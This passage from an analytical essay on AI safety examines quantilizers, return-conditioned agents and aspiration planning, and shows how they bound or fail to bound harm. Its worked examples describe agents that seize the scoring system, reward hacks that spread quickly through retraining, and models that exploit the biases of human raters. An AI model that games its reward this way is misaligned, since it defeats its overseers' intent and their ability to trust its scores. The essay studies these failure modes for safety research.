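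Suppose that 0.1% of states are corrupt, rewards run from 0 to 1, and at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of states are above any threshold $\delta$. The best threshold is $1-\sqrt{0.001}\approx0.968$. At least 3.2% of states pass it, so the quantilizer's chance of picking a corrupt one is at most $0.001/0.032$, or about 3.2%. Its average true reward is therefore at least $0.968^2\approx0.94$. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximises the observed reward can get almost no true reward.

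When the agent can't stay in one state, the natural extension is to sample among high-reward policies, but Everitt and colleagues show why this fails. If there is one corrupt state and many routes to it, nearly all of the high-reward policies collect their reward there, so sampling among them doesn't help. The quantilizer's bound still holds, but it is useless because harm was already common in the base distribution of policies. Everitt and colleagues fix this by requiring the candidate policies to earn their rewards in different states, though they describe the resulting algorithm as unsuitable for practical use.

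#### Carey's tests

Carey's experiments fall between the two approaches. His theory treats whole policies as the options, but his agents learn by imitating the actions in the top fraction $q$ of human demonstrations, ranked by a flawed proxy reward. In one task, a hopping robot should move forward, but the proxy rewards leaning forward, so an agent that maximises the proxy leans over and falls.

On all three of his tasks, the quantilizers did better on the true objective than reinforcement learning on the proxy. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and a pinball game, even though pinball was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. A shortage of data may be part of the reason, since the top 1% of demonstrations is 38 episodes in hopping but fewer than four in pinball.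 None of these tasks seems to involve much luck, so we can learn little from the results about the failure in the two-step example.

### Do labels without luck restore the bound?

In theory, the luck-free labels of ESPER and Dichotomy of Control do restore the bound, because a policy conditioned on such a label $z$ reproduces the recorded episodes with that label in their original proportions. No episode can then become more than $1/P(z)$ times as common as it was in the data, so

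$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{command }z)\ \le\ \frac{P(\text{harm})}{P(z)},$$

however random the environment is. (If the starting state is random, the label must not depend on that either.)

Success isn't a permitted label in the two-step example, because it reveals the randomly chosen state. But suppose that 99% of the agents that produced the data are careful and never take the harmful action, while the other 1% are reckless and always take it when unlucky. A label that identifies the kind of agent is permitted. The reckless agents have an average success rate of 1, and the careful ones have an average of 0.5.

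A user who commands an average of 1 gets the reckless agent, which does harm in half of its episodes. This rate equals the bound, $0.005/0.01=0.5$. Removing luck from the label hasn't prevented any harm, but it lets the user see how large the risk is. Using the label "success", which covers 50.5% of the data, the user would expect the rate of harm to rise by a factor of at most about 2, while the label "reckless", which covers 1%, gives the correct factor of 100.

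A quantilizer over policies could also choose among labels of this kind. It would rank the labels by average return, keep the top ones until they cover a fraction $q$ of the data, and draw one in proportion to its frequency. Dichotomy of Control already comes close, because it samples many latents and uses the best one, which is best-of-$n$ over plans. If the latents contain no information about luck, drawing $n$ of them multiplies harm by at most $n$.

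In practice some luck leaks into the labels, and for rare harms this matters a great deal. By the earlier argument, a leak of $\delta$ per step can change the probability of any event by up to $T\delta$ over $T$ steps, so the bound becomes

$$\frac{P(\text{harm})}{P(z)}+T\delta.$$

If the behaviour policy causes a disaster once in a million episodes and the label covers a tenth of the data, the first term is one in 100,000. A leak of 0.001 per step over ten steps adds one in 100, a thousand times as much. A leak too small to affect the average return could still remove all useful protection against a disaster.

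### The base distribution and repeated selection

Every version of the bound is relative to the base distribution, so relying on it requires trusting that distribution first. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The choice is probably safe, but only if someone knows that the heap is mostly sound. The paper also raises the questions of how to estimate the expected harm and how to choose an acceptable level of risk. It warns that adjusting $q$ can seem to improve performance until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. Adjusting a target return carries the same danger, and the risk is harder to see because the user sets $R$ while the risk depends on $P(R)$.

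*Embedded Agency* also expresses doubt that quantilization "tiles", meaning that a quantilizer that builds or modifies agents would produce more quantilizers. MIRI is a little more hopeful. A satisficer might build a maximizer because that is an effective way to reach a goal, but a quantilizer would rarely do so if its base distribution gives delegating to a maximizer a very low probability.

Retraining on the agent's own episodes changes the base distribution, so the choice between conditioning on a percentile and on a fixed return matters. In a deterministic environment with perfect training, each round of conditioning on the top 5% multiplies the possible harm by up to 20. After three rounds the factor can reach 8,000 relative to the original data, although each round alone looks like a mild quantilizer. Marks suggests always drawing a fixed share of the training episodes, perhaps half,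 from the original human demonstrations. With half, the factor grows more slowly but can still reach 210 after two rounds and 2,110 after three.

The factor doesn't compound in this way when the commanded return $R$ is fixed. After one round, every new episode returns $R$, so conditioning on $R$ again changes nothing and the factor stays at $1/P(R)$, where $P(R)$ is measured in the original data. This is an advantage over targeting a percentile if the trusted agent often earned $R$.

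## Return conditioning as a way to aim for enough

Someone who asks for a return of 50 because 50 is enough presumably doesn't want the agent to go to extremes to get it. Whether the agent goes to extremes depends on how it uses the target. It can plan to hit the target, act so that its average return matches the target, or copy what earlier agents did when they happened to hit it.

### Three agents with the same target

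Suppose the target return is 50 and the agent has three possible actions. Ordinary work returns 30 or 50 with equal probability. Ambitious work returns 50 or 90 with equal probability. The agent can also seize the scoring system and set its own return to exactly 50. The behaviour policy did ordinary work in 80% of episodes and ambitious work in 19.9%, and it seized the scoring system in 0.1%.

| What the agent does with the target | Ordinary work | Ambitious work | Seizes the scoring | Average return | Chance of exactly 50 | Absolute tracking error |
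|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the chance of exactly 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50 | 100% | 0 |
| Makes the expected return 50 (one way of several) | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% | 50 | 50% | 13.3 |
| Acts as past episodes that returned 50 did | 79.9% | 19.9% | 0.2% | 46.0 | 50.1% | 12.0 |

The first agent tracks its target perfectly, but it is clearly the worst of the three. Ordinary and ambitious work both depend on luck, so the only certain way to get exactly 50 is to seize the scoring system.

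The second agent can average 50 in many ways. Ordinary work averages 40 and ambitious work averages 70, so it could do ordinary work two thirds of the time and ambitious work the rest. It could also get the same average by seizing the scoring system every time, and nothing in the goal favours one solution over the other.

The third agent is the perfectly trained return-conditioned policy. It misses the target on average, but it seizes the scoring system only twice as often as the behaviour policy did.

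People often describe the third agent as if it were one of the other two. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) write in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* that the goal of a Decision Transformer is to make the expected return equal a particular value. A Decision Transformer isn't trained to do this, although the user may want it to.

### Does an exact target reward seizing control?

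The same confusion appears in a long exchange in the comments on *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, the 2022 post in which Marks set out three ways of conditioning on reward. A commenter points out that aiming for an exact score may be no safer than aiming for a high one, because an ordinary strategy might overshoot or undershoot, while an agent that had seized complete control could discard any surplus and hit the target exactly. Aiming for a modest score would then give the agent a reason to seek power.

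Marks replies that the commenter is describing a different kind of agent. An Online Decision Transformer conditioned on a return aims to imitate the past episodes that earned it, not to make that return likely. Marks argues that even if the network predicts by planning inside a world model, it should be planning to produce behaviour typical of that return.

Marks is right about one round of well-fitted training, as the table shows. Marks's reply is weaker for returns that are rare in the data, where the network has to extrapolate, and when the agent has bad luck partway through an episode. The commenter worries that an agent that has fallen behind will "go for broke", as the conditioned policy did in the earlier two-step example.

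The reply fails if the agent keeps retraining on its own episodes. In the example, seizing the scoring system succeeds every time and the other actions succeed half the time, so each round of conditioning on a return of 50 doubles the odds of seizing it. Its share grows from 0.1% to about 3% after five rounds, 51% after ten and 97% after fifteen. The third agent turns into the first, as expected from the convergence results for repeated success conditioning. A fixed target prevents this compounding only if the actions meet it reliably. If ordinary work meets the target only some of the time, retraining favors actions that meet it more reliably.

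A comment on *Decision transformer tool AIs are secret agent AIs* describes the same drift more generally. A model that learns to imitate fixed data is less goal-directed than one that repeatedly reinforces its own samples, but it is still somewhat goal-directed because it has to imitate agents that have goals. More rounds of reinforcement make the samples better but less varied.

### Can one discovered hack change everything?

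Marks and the commenter also disagree about how quickly new behaviour would spread. Marks expects it to spread slowly, which would give people time to notice a reward hack (a way of scoring well without doing what the designers wanted) and correct it. The commenter thinks one example could be enough, because a large network learns how its environment works. It might switch to a new strategy as soon as it discovers it, just as a rat that understands a maze goes straight to the food's new location after finding it there once.

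Marks and the commenter discuss an agent that aims for the top 5% of its past scores. Suppose it has stored 10,000 episodes with an average score of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and then happens to find a hack that scores 10,000. The commenter argues that the agent would have to completely revise its estimate of what scores are possible, and would start aiming for something near 10,000. Marks answers that a program calculates the target from the stored episodes, so the network doesn't have to estimate it. The top 5% contains 500 episodes, and 499 of them are ordinary. A policy that always hacked would predict those 499 very badly.

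Marks's arithmetic is right for a percentile. One extreme score moves the 95th percentile by only one place in the ranking, so it stays near 125. Other rules for choosing the target are much more sensitive to an extreme score. Srivastava and colleagues' command range, for example, depends on the mean and standard deviation of the best episodes. If 99 of the best 100 episodes scored 125 and the other scored 10,000, the range would be about 224 to 1,206. No ordinary episode scores close to that, so the agent's behaviour would depend on how the network extrapolates from the one hack.

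Even with a percentile target, the hack doesn't spread slowly for long. Suppose the hack works every time, training is perfect, and each round replaces all of the old data. Every hacked episode lands in the top 5%, so the share of hacked episodes grows twentyfold per round until they fill the top 5%.

| Round | Share of episodes that use the hack | Chance that a reviewer who checks 100 episodes sees one |
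|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 2 | 4% | 98% |
| 3 | 80% | almost 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

Reviewers would therefore have some warning, but not much. They would probably miss the hack in round 1, almost certainly notice it in round 2 if it were recognisable, and find it in most episodes by round 3. If half of the training data comes from the original human episodes, as Marks suggests, the hack's share is 2% in round 2 and 21% in round 3, but it still takes over in round 4.

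A fixed, moderate target protects better against this particular hack. An episode that scores 10,000 is never an example of how to score 110, so conditioning on 110 excludes it no matter how often the agent retrains. This protection disappears if the hack can produce a score of 110.

The commenter also mentions that someone could tell a language-trained agent about an exploit, so it wouldn't have to discover one. An imitator that knew about an exploit would use it only if it predicted that an episode with the commanded return had used it. An exploit is a much more natural explanation for a score of 10,000 than for a score of 110, which is a reason to prefer ordinary targets.

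The researcher Tomek Korbak asks where the change comes from in the first place. If a model generated complete episodes by itself, including the environment's responses, and then trained on them, it should not change on average. For episodes $\tau$ drawn from the model's own distribution $p_\theta$,

$$\mathbb E_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)\big]=\sum_\tau\nabla_\theta\,p_\theta(\tau)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

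Marks agrees and explains that the agent acts in the real environment. The systematic drift therefore comes from selecting episodes by their actual returns. Random drift can happen without selection. A habit that appears in 0.1% of episodes has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 episodes. A safe but rarely needed habit could disappear this way.

### Planning for an expected total

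Dima and colleagues build the second kind of agent directly. They call its goal an aspiration and assume the agent already has a correct model of its environment. The agent works backwards from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest expected totals it could still achieve from each state and after each action. When the target is a single number, the agent then repeats four steps.

1. For every action, it takes the current target, or the nearest value that the action's range allows.
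2. It picks one action whose adjusted target is at or below the current target and another whose adjusted target is at or above it.
3. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average of the two adjusted targets equal the current one.
4. After the environment responds, it sets a new target that sits at the same relative position in the new state's range as the old target did in the action's range.

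Suppose the target is 50 and an action leads with equal probability to a poor state, where the agent can get between 0 and 40 on average, or a rich state, where it can get between 40 and 100. Averaging these ranges gives the action's range, 20 to 70. The target is 60% of the way along that range, so the agent aims 60% of the way along the range of whichever state it reaches. That is 24 in the poor state and 76 in the rich one, which average 50.

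If the initial target is within range and the model is correct, the agent's expected total equals the target exactly, however random the environment is. The proof works backwards from the last time step. Because step 4 is linear, averaging over the possible next states gives the action's target. Return conditioning has no comparable guarantee outside nearly deterministic environments.

Rescaling the target makes the error in single episodes larger. An agent that kept aiming for 50 would get 40 in the poor state and 50 in the rich one, so it would average 45, with an average miss of 5. With the rescaled targets, it averages 50 but misses by an average of 26. Aiming for 40 in the poor state and 60 in the rich one would also average 50 and miss by only 10, so the basic rule for updating the target is far from the best available. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that lead to a low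 variance in the total return, and they show how to calculate that variance in advance.

An agent can also behave terribly while achieving the correct average. If asked to keep a house at an average of 20 degrees, it could toss a coin each morning and set the temperature to 0 or 40. An aspiration leaves the agent some freedom, which Dima and colleagues use to choose among actions by other criteria. One criterion measures how unpredictable the future could become if the agent later malfunctioned or set out to cause disorder. Another measures how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned from people. They advise against fully optimising any of these criteria, for the same reason that they avoid maximising reward, and prefer to make actions with better scores more likely. They also consider choosing randomly among adequate actions a modest safety measure, since a random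 action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

In the three-action example, the default-policy criterion would distinguish between the two solutions that average 50. The mixture of ordinary and ambitious work has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.05 from the behaviour policy, compared with 6.9 for always seizing the scoring system.

An aspiration can cover several quantities at once, including the probability of an event. For example, the user could ask for an expected return of 50 and at most a 0.1% chance that the agent seizes the scoring system. This guards against the event much more directly than asking for a modest return, but someone has to think of the event and the model has to predict it. The quantilizer's bound also covers harms that nobody has thought of.

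The method also treats "at least 50" differently than an ordinary satisficer does. An ordinary satisficer has no reason to stop at 50, because maximising the return also meets that goal. In Dima and colleagues' algorithm, the acceptable range tends to shrink as the episode goes on, and its upper end may fall below the highest achievable total, so an agent that begins as a satisficer can end up avoiding the maximum.

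### Learning the ranges

Without a model of the environment, the agent has to learn these ranges from experience. Attempts to do this with Q-learning have had mixed results.

The simplest version always aims for an action value at a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the way between the worst and best available. In a repeated slot-machine task, the average return rose linearly with $\lambda$, so the user could work out which fraction would give the return they wanted. That relation does not hold when actions affect later states. In one small environment, the average return was $20\lambda^2$, so setting $\lambda = 0.5$ gave 5 out of a possible 20.

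Rescaling the target at every step should fix this, but in experiments it worked worse than subtracting each reward from the target, as the Decision Transformer does. Subtraction doesn't guarantee that the average return matches the target. Suppose the target is 10 and the first action gives, with equal probability, a reward of 15, which ends the episode, or a reward of 1, after which the agent can collect the remaining 9. The agent averages 12.5, because it can't offset the extra 5 after the episode ends.

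Rescaling needs accurate value estimates. Ordinary Q-learning finds the best action as long as it ranks the actions correctly, even if every estimate is too low, but an agent aiming for a return of 50 has to know which action is worth 50. Early in training the estimates were too low, so agents took the highest-valued actions at the start of each episode and overshot the target. As training went on, they learned to avoid rewards towards the end of the episode. In a later version that learned the upper and lower values separately, rescaling matched subtraction after a million training steps in two simple environments, but it did poorly in an empty grid where the agent only had to walk to an exit.

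Dima and colleagues are more optimistic, saying that preliminary experiments with a single quantity suggest learning is viable. Nobody seems to have shown it working in a large environment.

### Better tracking can mean looser imitation

A return-conditioned policy with a critic lies between the first and third agents. The critic makes it better at achieving the target return by rejecting some of the actions the imitator would have taken.

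A simplified version of Doctor takes the candidate action whose estimated value is closest to the target. In the three-action example, the estimates are 40 for ordinary work, 70 for ambitious work and 50 for seizing the scoring system. The imitator proposes seizing the scoring system 0.2% of the time, and the critic selects it whenever it is proposed.

| Candidates per decision | Absolute tracking error | How often the agent seizes the scoring |
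|---|---|---|
| 1 (no critic) | 12.0 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 9.8 | 2% |
| 100 | 8.2 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 86% |

Once the error falls to about 10, all further improvement comes from seizing the scoring system more often. A benchmark that measured only return tracking would rank the last row highest.

As with best-of-$n$ sampling, choosing from ten candidates makes an action at most ten times as likely. A cautious user might accept that for one decision, but over ten decisions a sequence of actions can become up to ten billion times as likely.

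This example was chosen to show the conflict, and a critic doesn't always make behaviour worse. If the user's target is rare in the data because the demonstrators were clumsy, a critic may find a smooth way to reach it where an imitator would copy their mistakes. Q-ALIGN DT's critic stopped robots from falling over at low targets. But an imitator's safety comes from the behaviour it imitates, and the more the critic influences the policy, the more the user has to trust the critic instead. Planning with a learned model carries a similar risk, because an error in the model can make an untested plan look like the most reliable way to earn exactly 50.

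### When the score is only a proxy

The discussion so far has assumed that the return measures what the user wants, apart from the harm. Usually the return is only a proxy for that, and it is wrong in some episodes. A moderate target is attractive in this case because people trust the most extreme scores least.

Suppose the scores of honest episodes are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and each honest episode's true value equals its score. One episode in 10,000 is hacked, with a true value of 0 and a score drawn uniformly from 0 to 1,000. The table compares selecting episodes that score about $g$ with selecting episodes that score at least $g$.

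| $g$ | Hacked, score about $g$ | True value, score about $g$ | Hacked, score at least $g$ | True value, score at least $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% | 9.9 | 0.01% | 50.0 |
| 50 | 0.0003% | 50.0 | 0.02% | 58.0 |
| 70 | 0.002% | 70.0 | 0.4% | 73.4 |
| 90 | 0.7% | 89.3 | 74% | 23.8 |
| 100 | 40% | 59.8 | 99.7% | 0.3 |

A score of 70 is safe to ask for under either rule. At 90, an exact target still selects almost entirely honest episodes, while a threshold selects mostly hacked ones, because it includes every absurd score up to 1,000. This advantage of exact targets over the thresholds that quantilizers use depends on the hacked scores being spread out. If every hacked episode scored 90, then 88% of the episodes with a score of about 90 would be hacked. The first row again shows that a low target isn't automatically safe.

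#### How high a proxy score can go

How far a user can raise a threshold before it stops helping depends on the tails of the distributions, as *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (Kwa and Thomas, 2023) explains. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. It treats the proxy as the sum of a true value $V$ and an independent error $X$, and asks what happens to the average of $V$ among episodes with

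$$V+X\ \ge\ t$$

as $t$ grows without limit.

If the true value and the error both follow normal distributions, a high proxy score most likely comes from a moderately large value plus a moderately large error, because extreme values of either are very rare. Asking for a higher proxy score then keeps producing more true value. If the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential, a very high score most likely comes from an enormous error and an ordinary value.

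*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves that if the error is heavy-tailed in this sense and the tail of the true value is sufficiently lighter, the average of $V$ returns to what it was without selection. It also proves that if the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and $V$ has no upper limit, the average of $V$ grows without limit. In the heavy-tailed case, the average first rises and then falls back, so the best threshold is somewhere in the middle. The user can't find that threshold from the proxy alone.

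The "catastrophe" here is only a return to the average of the original data, and with independent errors selection can never do worse than that. One commenter therefore finds the word misleading. Another objects that independence is an implausible assumption. Smiles normally indicate happy people, for example, but in a world full of lifelike dolls they would indicate nothing. Errors of this kind are largest in unusual situations where the true value may also be low. In the hacked episodes above, a threshold of 100 lowers the true value to 0.3, far below the original average of 50.

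Light tails are also less reassuring without independence. The discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* includes a case where $V$ has a standard normal distribution and the proxy is exact unless $V$ lies between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a variance of 4. This proxy is more accurate than one that has the same error everywhere, yet very high scores now come almost entirely from errors. The average true value levels off where it would otherwise have kept growing. (The authors think that the limit is 0. It should be 1, because the selected cases pile up at the upper edge of the region that has errors.)

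Penalising distance from the original policy doesn't always help. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) find that a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence works when the error in the reward is light-tailed but fails when it is heavy-tailed. A comment on the earlier post cites a 2025 theorem by Cassidy Laidlaw. The theorem limits the gap between proxy and true reward if the two are correlated under the original policy and the chi-squared divergence from that policy is small.

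For conditioning there is a simple version of this idea. If the selected episodes make up a fraction $q$ of the data and the error has a standard deviation of $\sigma_X$, then

$$\mathbb E[X\mid\text{selected}]-\mathbb E[X]\ \le\ \sigma_X\sqrt{\frac1q-1}.$$

The bound holds even if the error depends on the true value, provided that the error's variance is finite. For the earlier behaviour policy with 100 random choices, a return of exactly 50 has $q=0.08$, so selecting it can raise the average error by at most 3.4 standard deviations. For a return of 70 or more, the limit is 160 standard deviations. Advocates of "soft optimization" similarly argue that the less strongly an agent selects for its objective, the less accurately anybody has to specify it. The bound carries over to the policy's own behaviour only if the policy reproduces the selected episodes, which luck can prevent.

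#### What the demonstrators left out of the score

Marks adds that human data may reflect values that the score omits. If people never knocked over a vase while working, an imitator is unlikely to do so either, even if the score ignores vases. Marks accepts a commenter's objection that an imitator can still make a mistake and end up closer to the vase than any person ever was, where the data contain no examples to follow.

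A similar argument supports conditioning language models on human ratings instead of training them to maximise those ratings. Reinforcement learning pushes the model towards the answers that raters like best, including answers that exploit their biases. A model conditioned on a good rating that people often earn should give a variety of answers of about that quality, and exploit raters less. It will still exploit them somewhat, especially as the requested rating becomes more extreme. Learning the whole range of answers at every rating is also harder than finding one good answer, and performance tends to suffer.

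### What it costs to limit optimization

Google DeepMind took the view in 2025 that limiting optimization reduces performance too much. This objection seems strong for difficult tasks. Suppose a task takes 30 correct decisions in a row and the demonstrators make each one correctly half the time. They succeed about once in a billion attempts. If a rule prevents the agent from using any plan more than 1,000 times as often as the demonstrators did, the agent will still succeed less than once in a million attempts.

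Mild selection is enough when the starting policy is already competent. Demonstrators who make each decision correctly 90% of the time succeed in 4% of attempts, and making their successful episodes 24 times as common would be enough to succeed every time. This dependence on a competent policy limits the use of mild selection for getting abilities that nobody has demonstrated, as Marks recognises. He introduces online training because an imitator can do little better than the best people in its data. But online training also lets hacks spread, so recovering the lost performance sacrifices some of the safety.

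The objection has less force when the user wants a moderate amount. Someone who needs 20 apples loses nothing when the agent doesn't buy 2,000. They may lose reliability, though, because an agent limited to familiar methods can't switch to an unfamiliar one that always delivers exactly 20. In the three-action example, a user who keeps the imitator's restraint gets a return of exactly 50 only half the time.

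### Experiments that are still missing

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a moderate target keeps a return-conditioned agent from using a tempting reward hack. The closest is the simulated clinic, where Doctor caused fewer adverse events with a lower target. But the reward already penalised those events, so the result doesn't show whether a lower target also reduces harms that the reward leaves out.

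Marks proposed several suitable tests. One uses a small grid world where the agent should water tomatoes but can score just as well by putting a bucket on its head. The agent would first learn from people who water the tomatoes, then train on its own episodes while researchers record how quickly its use of the bucket increases. Another test would train a model to write summaries using a fixed reward model, a setting where stronger optimization is known to produce summaries that people dislike. A commenter suggested adding artificial exploits to the game NetHack.

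Marks also asked whether such an agent would discover a known bug in the Atari game Qbert that gives unlimited points. Qbert would be an awkward game for testing moderate targets, because the Decision Transformer missed its targets there by a very wide margin. When an agent follows its target that poorly, a test can't show whether its behavior comes from the lower target or from its failure to follow targets.
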